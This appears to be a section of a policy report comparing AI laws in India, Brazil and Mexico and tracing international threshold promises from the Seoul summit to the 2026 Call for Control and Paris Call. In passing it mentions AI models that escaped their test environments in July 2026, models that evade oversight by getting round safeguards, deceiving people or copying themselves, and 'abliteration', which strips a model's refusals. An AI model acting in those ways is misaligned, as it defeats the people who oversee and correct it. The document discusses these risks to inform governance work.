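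Binding rules come from internet law. In February 2026 the ministry amended its rules for online intermediaries, the companies that carry or help to create other people's content. These companies must label synthetic audio and video. Companies that offer tools for making it must also take reasonable technical measures against unlawful material, including child abuse images, intimate images made without consent and material about making explosives or arms. A company that fails to act can lose its safe harbour, the protection from liability for what its users do.

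The arms clause is perhaps the closest any of the five countries has come to a binding red line on weapons. Much like the EU's newest bans, it requires the maker of an AI tool to put safeguards in place. However, the rules cover only sound and images, so they would not apply to a chatbot's written instructions for growing a pathogen, the case that most worries campaigners for red lines.

India has five provisions on incident reporting, more than any other jurisdiction in the survey outside the EU. The February rules require intermediaries to pass on evidence of certain crimes. Companies must notify CERT-In, the national cyber emergency team, of cyberattacks within six hours, and CERT-In's newer guidelines mention attacks carried out with AI. This duty applies only to attacks, so a model that escaped from its test environment without breaking into anything might never be reported. The AI Governance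 Guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents that carries no penalties, so that companies have less reason to hide their failures. Schwab and colleagues found no other country that had deliberately left out penalties.

### Brazil

Brazil would have the strictest law of the five if Congress passed bill 2338/2023. According to Senate records, the Senate approved the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, in March 2025. The bill is still before the Chamber.

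The list of bans in Brazil's AI bill grew in the Senate. As introduced in May 2023, the bill prohibited harmful subliminal techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups and social scoring by the state, and restricted facial recognition by the police, according to AGORA's English version, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). Inside Global Tech's *Key Vote Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) reported that a June 2024 draft added bans on autonomous weapons, predicting crime from personality, and AI that helps people sexually abuse or exploit children. BNamericas' *Brazil's AI bill ready for vote* reported that the weapons ban was still in the text put to the Senate vote. That ban may achieve little, because the same draft exempted systems developed exclusively for defence.

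The Senate also narrowed one ban. The 2023 text covered subliminal techniques that "aim at or result in" harmful behaviour, but the Senate's version covers only systems made "with the purpose of" causing it. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), an alliance of Brazilian digital rights groups, wants that phrase removed because a developer's intention is hard to prove. Intent would be hard to prove under almost any red line. For example, a ban that depends on intent would not have covered the escapes of July 2026.

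The Senate added duties for developers of general-purpose AI that carries systemic risk, which DataGuidance, a regulatory news service, describes as risk to individual and social fundamental rights. The bill would also require companies to report serious incidents, by deadlines that each sector's authorities would set. Along with bills in Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, it is one of the few texts outside the EU that would require developers to assess systemic risks, evaluate their systems and report incidents.

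The Chamber has repeatedly postponed the vote. In June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, said that the bill first needed an understanding with the Senate (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). By July the vote had slipped until after the October elections (Startupi, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). On 5 November the Chamber's website still listed no date for a vote and no opinion from the rapporteur, the deputy who prepares the text (The Rio Times, *Brazil’s AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026). In late November the government was trying to get its digital bills through Congress before the end of the year (Record News, *Governo articula projetos para colocar regras no ambiente digital*). On 3 December the Chamber approved the main text of one of them, which covers competition among large technology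 companies and does not include the AI bill, by 311 votes to 160 (Último Segundo, *Câmara aprova regras de concorrência para big techs*, 2026).

If the Chamber changes the text at all, the bill goes back to the Senate. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even with a vote this month, it would not bind most companies before the end of 2028.

One reason for the difficulty is that the Senate's text would make AI developers pay Brazilian authors, artists and publishers for the work they train on. But the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, takes the dangers of frontier AI seriously. In November he told a conference that leaders of large AI companies were worried about losing control of the technology, according to Correio Braziliense's *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro* (2026). He also argued that traditional legislation cannot keep pace with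 the technology and called for flexible mechanisms that allow frequent updates, which may be hard to reconcile with a permanent ban.

Brazilian institutions that can act without Congress have already done so. The electoral court restricts synthetic campaign material, and its rules are binding for the 2026 elections. The National Council of Justice, which oversees the courts, requires courts to report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours and can order corrections if they don't report them. This is one of only three reporting duties in the survey with both a deadline and a consequence. Neither body has authority over companies that train models.

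### Mexico

Mexican legislators have introduced dozens of AI bills since 2023, but the country still had no general AI law at the end of 2025. Senator Ricardo Monreal's bill of April 2024, one of the most detailed, borrowed the EU's risk tiers and would have banned systems in the highest tier.

Mexico has yet to pass a general AI law partly because Article 73 of its constitution, which lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, does not include AI. Several legislators want to amend the article first. An amendment needs two-thirds of the votes in both houses and the approval of most state legislatures. The governing coalition won those majorities in 2024 for a far more disputed reform of the courts, so a lack of votes probably does not explain the delay.

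In Mexico, the most visible demand for regulation has come from voice actors, who protested in Mexico City in July 2025 for protection against voice cloning. The national electoral institute had used an imitation of the late dubbing actor José Lavat in a TikTok video. As in South Korea, legislators hear much more about fakes than about pathogens or runaway AI agents. Mexico already punishes people who share intimate images without consent, under a 2021 reform known as the Olimpia Law.

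Trade rules also limit what Mexico can demand from developers. Its agreement with the United States and Canada, in force since 2020, generally forbids each country from requiring access to a program's source code as a condition of selling it there, though a regulator may ask for the code in a specific investigation. Japan accepted a similar rule in its 2019 digital trade agreement with the United States. Both agreements would probably allow a country to require tests of how a model behaves, since testers don't need the source code, but not to require developers to hand over the code for inspection before every release.

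### How much of this is binding

Schwab and colleagues counted provisions instead of laws, to separate what governments discuss from what they require. They searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions for rules on general-purpose AI in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting misuse, and reporting serious incidents. A text qualified if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or if it addressed a risk specific to such models. Any rule on loss of control or CBRN weapons qualified automatically. For most entries, an AI model proposed the coding and a researcher checked it against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the results for each country.

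By 30 July 2026 the researchers had found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22%) were in binding law. Of those 85, the EU had 26, Brazil 18, South Korea eight, India one and Japan none. Brazil's 18 come from criminal law and from rules for courts and elections, because the bill is not yet law. The counts are a poor measure of how strict the rules are, because the researchers made one entry for each section of a document, however demanding it was.

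The survey leaves out two of the seven governments, China and Mexico. It excludes China because it covers only jurisdictions without a frontier developer. The Latin American countries in its sample are Brazil, Chile and Peru.

Its best-known finding, stated in the abstract as no jurisdiction outside the EU imposing a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, needs a correction. The results section lists two binding provisions that apply to the company that built the model, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's AI Basic Act. The discrepancy may arise because Article 30 only requires companies that offer high-impact AI to make an effort to have it verified and certified beforehand. Only the EU therefore has a firm duty to test. South Korea has a firmer duty to assess the risks of high-performance models, but the paper counts it under risk assessment.

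### More to build on for bans on uses

Of the 382 provisions, 127 prohibit something. Ninety prohibit a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. There may be fewer than 24 bans on capabilities, because the researchers had no separate category for behaviour and could have counted rules about what a system does by itself as rules about capabilities. None of the 127 prohibitions takes effect at a set threshold of capability.

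Schwab and colleagues found only one prohibition on CBRN weapons and none on offensive cyber capabilities. They conclude that national practice could provide little basis for an agreement on the most severe risks. That is right about AI law but understates what governments already forbid, because the survey leaves out defence and national security and does not count general laws that never mention AI. All five countries have joined the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, but they have no rule on AI models that might help someone violate those conventions.

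A shared text would be easiest to write on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images, where governments can extend existing criminal law, though some would have to change their laws to do so. Japan's national child pornography law concerns images of real children, and in 2025 Tottori prefecture passed its own ordinance against AI images made from real children's photographs. Election deepfakes are another candidate, since Brazil and South Korea already have binding rules, although China has no competitive national elections to protect.

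The governments would first have to agree on what a ban on loss of control would cover. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions. Under the EU's voluntary code, developers decide in advance when they will not proceed. Other jurisdictions in the survey describe the danger as AI deceiving humans or replicating itself, and no two of these texts share a threshold. The international campaign concentrates on dangers like this, on which the five countries in this section have the least law.

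Detection is a weakness in every kind of ban. More than half of the 127 prohibitions do not say how a breach would be noticed. The strictest prohibitions, the absolute bans, do worst, with 27 of 39 naming no method. Many of these are criminal laws, which rely on a victim or witness to complain. This can work for a sexual deepfake, because the person in it may find out, but a model that has learned to help with weapons has no victim until somebody uses it.

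### Closing the gaps at home first

Schwab and colleagues argue that governments do not have to wait for an international agreement to repair their own laws. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, including Japan, South Korea and India, have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. A government could give its body that power without international agreement on which capabilities to ban. It could also add a way to detect violations of a ban it already has. Dubai's financial centre did roughly this in 2026, when it created a certification scheme for AI rules it had adopted in 2023. A country too small to penalise a developer could send its incident records to the EU's AI Office, which can act on them.

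Much of this is sensible, and a treaty would need the same institutions anyway. If seven governments promised to keep dangerous models off their markets, each would still need people able to test models and block them. Countries with working institutes would also know more about what a test can prove before they wrote one into a treaty.

But some of the gaps are deliberate. India withdrew its permission requirement after two weeks of protest. South Korea wrote criteria that its own officials believed no model met, and then suspended the fines. Japan chose a law without penalties because it wanted more AI. These governments feared that strict rules would drive away investment or hold back their own companies, and they will keep fearing this as long as each has to act alone. If so, an agreement might have to come before strict national rules, because it would assure each government that the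 others were taking the same risk. The UN panel's finding that most countries lack the expertise to assess a frontier model is another reason to start with an agreement, since the seven governments could jointly fund an institute that few of them could staff alone.

If each country fixes its own rules separately, a later agreement could be harder to reach. Schwab and colleagues themselves cite the warning that companies build their compliance around each country's requirements and then find it expensive to change. The EU and South Korea have already chosen computing thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Sharing incident records with the EU also has a drawback, because the partner with more staff and money tends to set the agenda and choose the methods.

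Anton Leicht makes the more basic objection that countries without a frontier developer should focus on how people use AI and stop trying to constrain those who build it. Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries already focus on use. Their laws apply mainly to the companies, platforms and public bodies that use AI, and national regulators can enforce them without outside help.

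## The Seoul promise of 2024 to set risk thresholds

In May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work together to define the point at which an AI model's risks count as severe. Governments had not tried to agree on common risk thresholds for AI before. The group hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in February 2025, but neither that summit's statement nor the following one contained any.

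The promise belongs to a series of summits that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. There, 28 governments and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or unintentional. The signatories included the United States and all of the seven except Mexico. South Korea and Britain chaired the second summit, held in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, ten countries and the EU endorsed a general declaration and agreed to link their AI safety institutes. Of the seven, only the EU, Japan and South Korea took part. A larger group of ministers made the promise on thresholds the next day.

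### What the ministers promised

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two severe risks. One is that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is that a model could evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating or deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without explicit permission.

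These overlap with the scientists' red lines from Beijing two months earlier, but the ministers left out cyberattacks, power-seeking, nuclear and radiological weapons, and any help a model might give to a government's own weapons programme.

For both risks, the ministers planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the summit in France, less than nine months away. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement to develop shared thresholds, and the headline of Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* described the countries as setting "red lines".

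The thresholds were to mark the point at which a risk becomes severe if nobody takes precautions. A company could still sell a model above the threshold once it had added suitable safeguards, so the thresholds would not have been red lines in the strict sense. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, explained that companies themselves would set the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while governments would set those "where risks become severe".

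A usable shared threshold would have needed a capability, a test for it and a result that triggers a duty. The statement includes only the capabilities. For biological weapons, for example, the ministers would have had to decide how much a model must improve novices' performance before its help counts as "meaningful".

The text was broader than the EU's AI Act in one respect, because its thresholds were to cover a model's development as well as its release. They could therefore have applied to systems like those that escaped during testing in July 2026.

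### From Seoul to Paris and New Delhi

The EU, India, Japan, Mexico and South Korea signed the ministers' statement. Brazil did not, although it had signed at Bletchley. China's representatives joined the discussion on safety, but China did not sign either.

| Summit | Which of the seven signed | United States | What the text contains on thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | All but Mexico | Signed | Nothing |
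| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | All but Brazil and China | Signed | A plan to propose shared thresholds by the next summit |
| Paris, February 2025 | All seven | Refused | Nothing; it "notes" the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | All seven | Signed | Nothing |

The Paris text, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with its list of signatories, is mainly about access to AI, jobs, energy and sustainable development. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only risks they promise to address are those to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false or misleading content. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the text failed to build on the safety commitments of earlier summits, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action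 Summit*.

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi went further in the same direction. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never "threshold", "risk" or "safety". Its section on secure AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions. By 24 February, 91 countries and organisations had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The United States, Britain and Russia were among them.

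The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU delegations received on 10 February, already contained nothing on thresholds and is almost identical to the final version. American objections in the last days of the talks therefore do not explain why the final text contains so little. Earlier drafts may have been different.

All seven governments have signed two joint texts on AI, but both required almost nothing of them. Only one summit statement gave governments a task concerning dangerous models, and two of the seven did not sign it, including the only one with frontier developers.

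### Why the work lapsed

The host of each summit chose its theme. Britain chose safety, South Korea added innovation and inclusivity, France chose "action" and India chose "impact". Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reported that the Paris summit sidelined discussion of AI risks, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from hazards to spreading AI's benefits. But France and India had both signed the Seoul statement and could have put thresholds on the agenda, and governments that had never made the promise could not have stopped them.

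The United States had also changed its position. The Biden administration signed in Seoul, but Donald Trump returned to office three weeks before the Paris summit. Vice-President JD Vance warned there that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, and the United States refused to sign the summit's statement even though it set no thresholds. This made an agreement that included American developers much less likely. The change of administration does not explain why the promise had produced so little in the eight months before Trump took office, or why the five signatories among the seven did not continue on their own.

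A more basic problem was that nobody was responsible for writing the proposals. The Seoul statement did not appoint a chair or a drafting group, and the summits have no permanent secretariat to remind a new host of what was promised at the last summit. A scientific report on AI safety, mentioned in the same statement and also due before the French summit, had a chair, Yoshua Bengio, and a team of writers. It came out on time, and a second edition followed in 2026.

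France and India set up a working group on AI governance before the Paris summit, with 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups. It met for seven months, most of the time available for setting the thresholds, but it had a different task. According to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by its co-chairs Singh and Verdier, the group mapped the issues that AI governance should cover, from technical standards to linguistic diversity. Its discussions on making national rules compatible were inconclusive. It also compiled a review of existing initiatives but did not publish it, because the rapporteurs had "neither the capacity nor the legitimacy" to check what organisations had reported about themselves. The group would have struggled even more to check whether a company's model had crossed a threshold.

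Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027 and wants to give the series "stable and effective processes", according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). That might solve part of the problem. But Switzerland has also chosen a new motto, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the United Arab Emirates will take over as host in 2028.

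### The companies' own thresholds

Sixteen companies made a separate promise in Seoul the day before the ministers made theirs. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is in some ways stricter than the ministers' statement. Each company promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and to publish a safety framework by the French summit. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. It should also be possible to tell whether a model has breached a threshold.

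The companies promised to take advice from their home governments "as appropriate" and to align their thresholds with international agreements that those governments had joined. That promise would have covered common thresholds if the ministers had produced them in a form that counted as such an agreement. Each company wrote its own thresholds because there were no common ones.

The resulting frameworks are hard to compare. Many use if-then rules, in which a model that reaches a given capability triggers a given response. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition of Bengio's report, shows that companies classify risk differently. Microsoft has four risk levels and requires further review and safeguards at the top two. Amazon sets "critical capability thresholds" for help with CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. Anthropic built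 its framework around numbered safety levels, each with its own safeguards.

Four more companies joined after the summit, but by November 2025 eight of the twenty signatories had not published the framework they promised, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also shows no framework for France's Mistral, and one from Samsung that covers only AI that runs on its devices. Of the six signatories based in the EU, China or South Korea, only the Korean company Naver had published a framework for severe risks.

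The frameworks that companies did publish are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Many also used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for steps as important as pausing development. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But when a promise's wording leaves the choice to the company, an outsider can hardly tell whether the company has broken it.

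Anthropic's experience suggests that better thresholds would not have been enough. In 2023 the company published the first such framework, which became one of the templates for the Seoul commitments. It rewrote the framework in February 2026, three days after the New Delhi declaration came out. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but that passing did not prove the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they end.

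When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold, it treated the model as if it had and added the safeguards. Governments could write the same rule into an agreement, requiring developers to treat a model as above the threshold unless they can show it is below. Without this rule, the threshold would constrain developers least when the evidence is unclear, as it already usually is in biology.

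The new policy also dropped the commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptably low. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain the company's reasoning that if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. They were initially critical but came to prefer openness about this to a promise the company would probably not keep. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed weaker safeguards if competitors did not match them. The Seoul text did not rule out such a change, because it let companies revise their approach if they published their reasons.

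If Anthropic's reasoning is right, governments have more reason to set thresholds themselves, because a company risks less by stopping when its competitors, including the leading American developers, have to stop too.

### Was the promise too vague to fail?

The ministers arguably promised very little. They "recognised", "acknowledged" and "planned", and they called the deadline an "ambition", so no government broke an obligation by missing it. None had to explain itself either, because the statement did not require progress reports. But the statement did name a task and a date, so readers can see that the work was not done. The later summit declarations contain less that can be checked.

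Defenders of the Seoul summit reply that it gave later agreements terms to use. Two international texts of 2026, the Call for Control and the Paris Call, cite the summit, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to build on and enforce the companies' voluntary commitments. Laws have also adopted the idea of a published framework. The EU's Code of Practice requires one from its signatories, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

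But much of this vocabulary is older than the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. The laws also follow the companies' promise more than the ministers', because they require developers to publish their thresholds but let them choose what those thresholds are.

The ministers themselves described two dangers in wording that five of the seven governments accepted. That wording would save negotiators some time, particularly on loss of control, for which national laws have no common definition. Brazil and China would still have to agree to it, and someone would have to add the tests and limits that the ministers left for later.

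## The Call for Control and the Paris Call of 2026

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York. It brought capability thresholds back into an international declaration, more than two years after the ministers in Seoul had promised to propose some. On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France followed with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which AI companies signed alongside governments. Both are political declarations and are not legally binding.

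The President of the European Commission signed the Call for Control when it came out, but the other six governments did not. None of the seven signed the Paris Call in November, although the Dutch government's list of signatories includes Japan.

### What the leaders asked for in September

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, pointed to the attack on Hugging Face to show why governments had to act quickly. Their text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), insists that AI remain under human direction, oversight and control. It contains three requests:

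- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

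The testing clause is weaker than the word "mandatory" suggests. The leaders addressed it to companies, but a company can only bind itself. Only a law could make its competitors test too, and the leaders did not promise to pass one. They also did not say what should happen to a model that fails. If testers found that a model helps novices grow a pathogen, the company could still release it without violating the text. More testing before release would not have prevented the July escapes, because those happened during testing.

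The text does not define how much access is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already suggested giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, according to CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*. The leaders could have adopted that standard but chose vaguer wording.

Sharing incident reports would help most of the seven, which know little about what happens inside AI laboratories in California. But governments would first have to agree on what to report. India's six-hour rule, for example, covers only cyberattacks, so an escape that harmed nobody might count as an incident in the EU but not in India.

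The proposed institution is the most ambitious part. For it to work, somebody would have to set a threshold, measure whether a model had crossed it, bring governments together and decide what to do next. The leaders described only the step of bringing governments together. Unlike a red line, which would require the developer to stop at the threshold, this proposal would start talks between governments, and the developer could continue during them.

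DC News' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reported, citing Politico, that Stubb preferred a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency inspects nuclear material in states that have accepted inspections, and it can report a breach to the UN Security Council. An institution that "enables" verification might do much less, such as publish test methods for others to use. Stubb did not insist on his model, because he did not want anyone to reject the idea simply for placing the institution inside the UN.

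Støre hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject, since both are smaller and more focused than the UN. The G20 is more promising for the seven governments because all of them belong to it, while only Japan and the EU take part in the G7. Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, did not sign the Call for Control but said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the presidency.

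The leaders did not ask for slower development. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that several technology executives, including Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had asked for it only days before.

### Who signed in September

The list of 21 September contains Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, two of them from Finland. China, Japan, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Korea are not on it. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, also listed the United States, Britain and France as absent, but did not report why any of them stayed out.

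The non-Western signatories included Kenya, Singapore, Kazakhstan, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa. South Africa belongs to the BRICS group of emerging economies, as do China, India and Brazil. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued that safeguards need international cooperation because the risks cross borders. He also wanted to "bring more countries along".

The EU's position is harder to classify. Eight of its 27 member states signed: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. France, Italy and Poland were among those that did not. Von der Leyen's signature shows where the Commission stands, but she cannot commit the member states on her own. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's decision to sign a non-binding accord with Switzerland, because the Council, where the national governments sit, had not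 approved it. The Council would probably have to approve even a non-binding agreement among the seven before the EU could be a reliable party to it.

### What governments and companies promised in Paris

The Paris text is longer, and its signatories made commitments of their own instead of only calling on others to act. It cites the Seoul companies' commitments and the Call for Control as groundwork. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists four research and campaign groups and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. Google and Meta did not sign.

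**Evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It would focus on cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, which the EU's voluntary code also covers. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public repository. Much of the technical work would go through an existing network of government evaluation bodies, whose founding members in 2024 included the EU, Japan and South Korea. Those three could help write the common tests without signing anything new.

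The developers' own promise on testing is weaker. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which summarises the French presidency's communiqué, reports that developers will make it possible for independent experts to evaluate their systems. In the full text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promise to support such evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that already lets outsiders test some of its models can therefore keep this promise without changing anything.

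**Safety standards.** The signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, throughout a model's life. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU places a firm legal duty on developers to test their models, so elsewhere there may be little to comply with until governments write the rules.

**Shutdown.** Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". This clause is the most relevant to the July incidents because it applies before release, a stage the EU's AI Act may not cover. If an escaped model is still running on the developer's computers, the developer can stop it by switching it off, but only after someone notices the escape. The promise would not cover a model that had copied itself to someone else's machines, because the developer would no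 longer control it.

Open-weight models are also beyond its reach once people have downloaded them. The developers acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's refusals by altering the internal mechanism that produces them. They said it was important to address this risk while preserving the benefits of open-weight development, but did not promise any particular measure.

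**Early warning.** Companies and governments committed to sharing information on serious cyber and control incidents, and on warning signs of serious harm. They only "recognize the value" of agreeing on how to classify incidents, and they will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

The governments' clearest promise about their own conduct is to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation. An outsider could check whether a government has done this. On liability, the governments only recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

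The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the subjects that urgently need results, but the Canadian version omits the word. The difference has little practical effect, because no version explains who would verify what.

### Why Japan did not sign

The Canadian list of 9 November contains Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The Dutch list from the next morning adds Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. Those nine are the host and the eight countries whose leaders took part in the meeting, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names only the first six as signatories. At least Japan, then, is probably on the Dutch list because it attended, not because it signed.

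Japan's Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara announced on 10 November that Japan had decided not to sign, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He said the government was still considering its response and that nobody should prejudge a particular approach at this stage, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及*.

At the meeting the evening before, Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had described loss of control and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks as new security challenges that countries can only address together. She shared the goal of making frontier AI safe but argued that countries could reach it in different ways, including in how they supervise developers. She wanted more international discussion of how to manage the risks without holding back innovation. Japan was reviewing its AI Promotion Act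 and hoped to host an AI summit soon.

Japan therefore accepts that loss of control is a danger but has not agreed to a common way of preventing it. A shared ban on a specific outcome that let each state choose how to supervise its companies would fit Takaichi's position better than a shared system of supervision. Even such a ban might not win Japan's agreement, because the Paris text already leaves safety standards to national authorities, and neither Kihara nor Takaichi said which approach Japan did not want to prejudge.

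Japan also had little time to decide. The French invitation arrived only in the second half of the previous week, according to the Jiji Press report *高市首相、ＡＩ対応で国際連携呼び掛け*. Kihara mentioned this when explaining why Takaichi attended, not as a reason for refusing to sign.

Three EU member states signed in Paris, but the EU itself did not, and the French presidency listed no official EU representative among the participants. France was the only one of the six signatories that had not already signed the Call for Control, so Macron brought in companies but hardly any new governments.

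The United States sent its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, to the meeting but did not sign. It had already declined a related French proposal for a G7 group that would test advanced models and share information about incidents. A White House official called that plan vague and worried about needless bureaucracy, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico report. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that Washington had not been ready to join a statement with the other six members, which include Japan. If her account is complete, Japan may be more open to sharing incident reports than its absence from the Paris list suggests.

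### How near the texts come to a red line

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Nothing | Nothing |
| Closest provision to a ban | "Mandatory" tests before release, with no consequence for failing | Shutdown mechanisms, including during training and internal use |
| Who is supposed to act | Companies, governments and UN members in general | The companies and governments that signed |
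| Starting date | None | None |
| Penalty | None | None |
| Capability thresholds | States would meet after a model crosses one | None |

The Call for Control has the better design for a red line. It combines thresholds, verification and an institution. A negotiator could turn it into a capability-based line by setting the thresholds and forbidding the release of any model above them. But it contains no date and, like the Seoul promise, no drafting group. Hindustan Times notes that governments would still have to negotiate the details.

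The Paris Call is further from a ban than the September text, but unlike that text, it includes promises by several leading developers about their own models, including unreleased ones. A red line that restricted training or testing would need commitments at least as strong from developers or from the governments that regulate them.

### The critics and the signatories

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the three organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The criticism is fair because the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or penalties, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out.

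Macron announced the outcome on 9 November, writing that the participants agreed on the problem and had to act together. His office presented the text as the first to unite companies' commitments behind a coordinated international response. That is generous, since sixteen companies made commitments in Seoul in 2024, some of them stricter, but the companies and ministers signed separate texts there rather than the same one, as they did in Paris. A common repository of test results would help with any later ban, because regulators cannot enforce a limit that they measure in different ways.

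The Paris Call offers little support for the more general defence of weak texts, that they bring in governments that would refuse a strong one. Signing it committed governments to very little, yet only six had signed by 10 November, compared with 20 countries at the launch of the Call for Control. The short notice may explain some of the difference, and other governments can still sign.

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, criticised the Call for Control for a different reason. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told the news agency AWP that governments are losing control of AI companies, not of the technology, cash.ch reported. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate and that the companies could carry on in the meantime. Spielkamp wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing European law and the laws against hacking, and to make developers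 liable. He expected the irresponsible behaviour to end quickly if executives faced prison or their companies faced fines in the billions.

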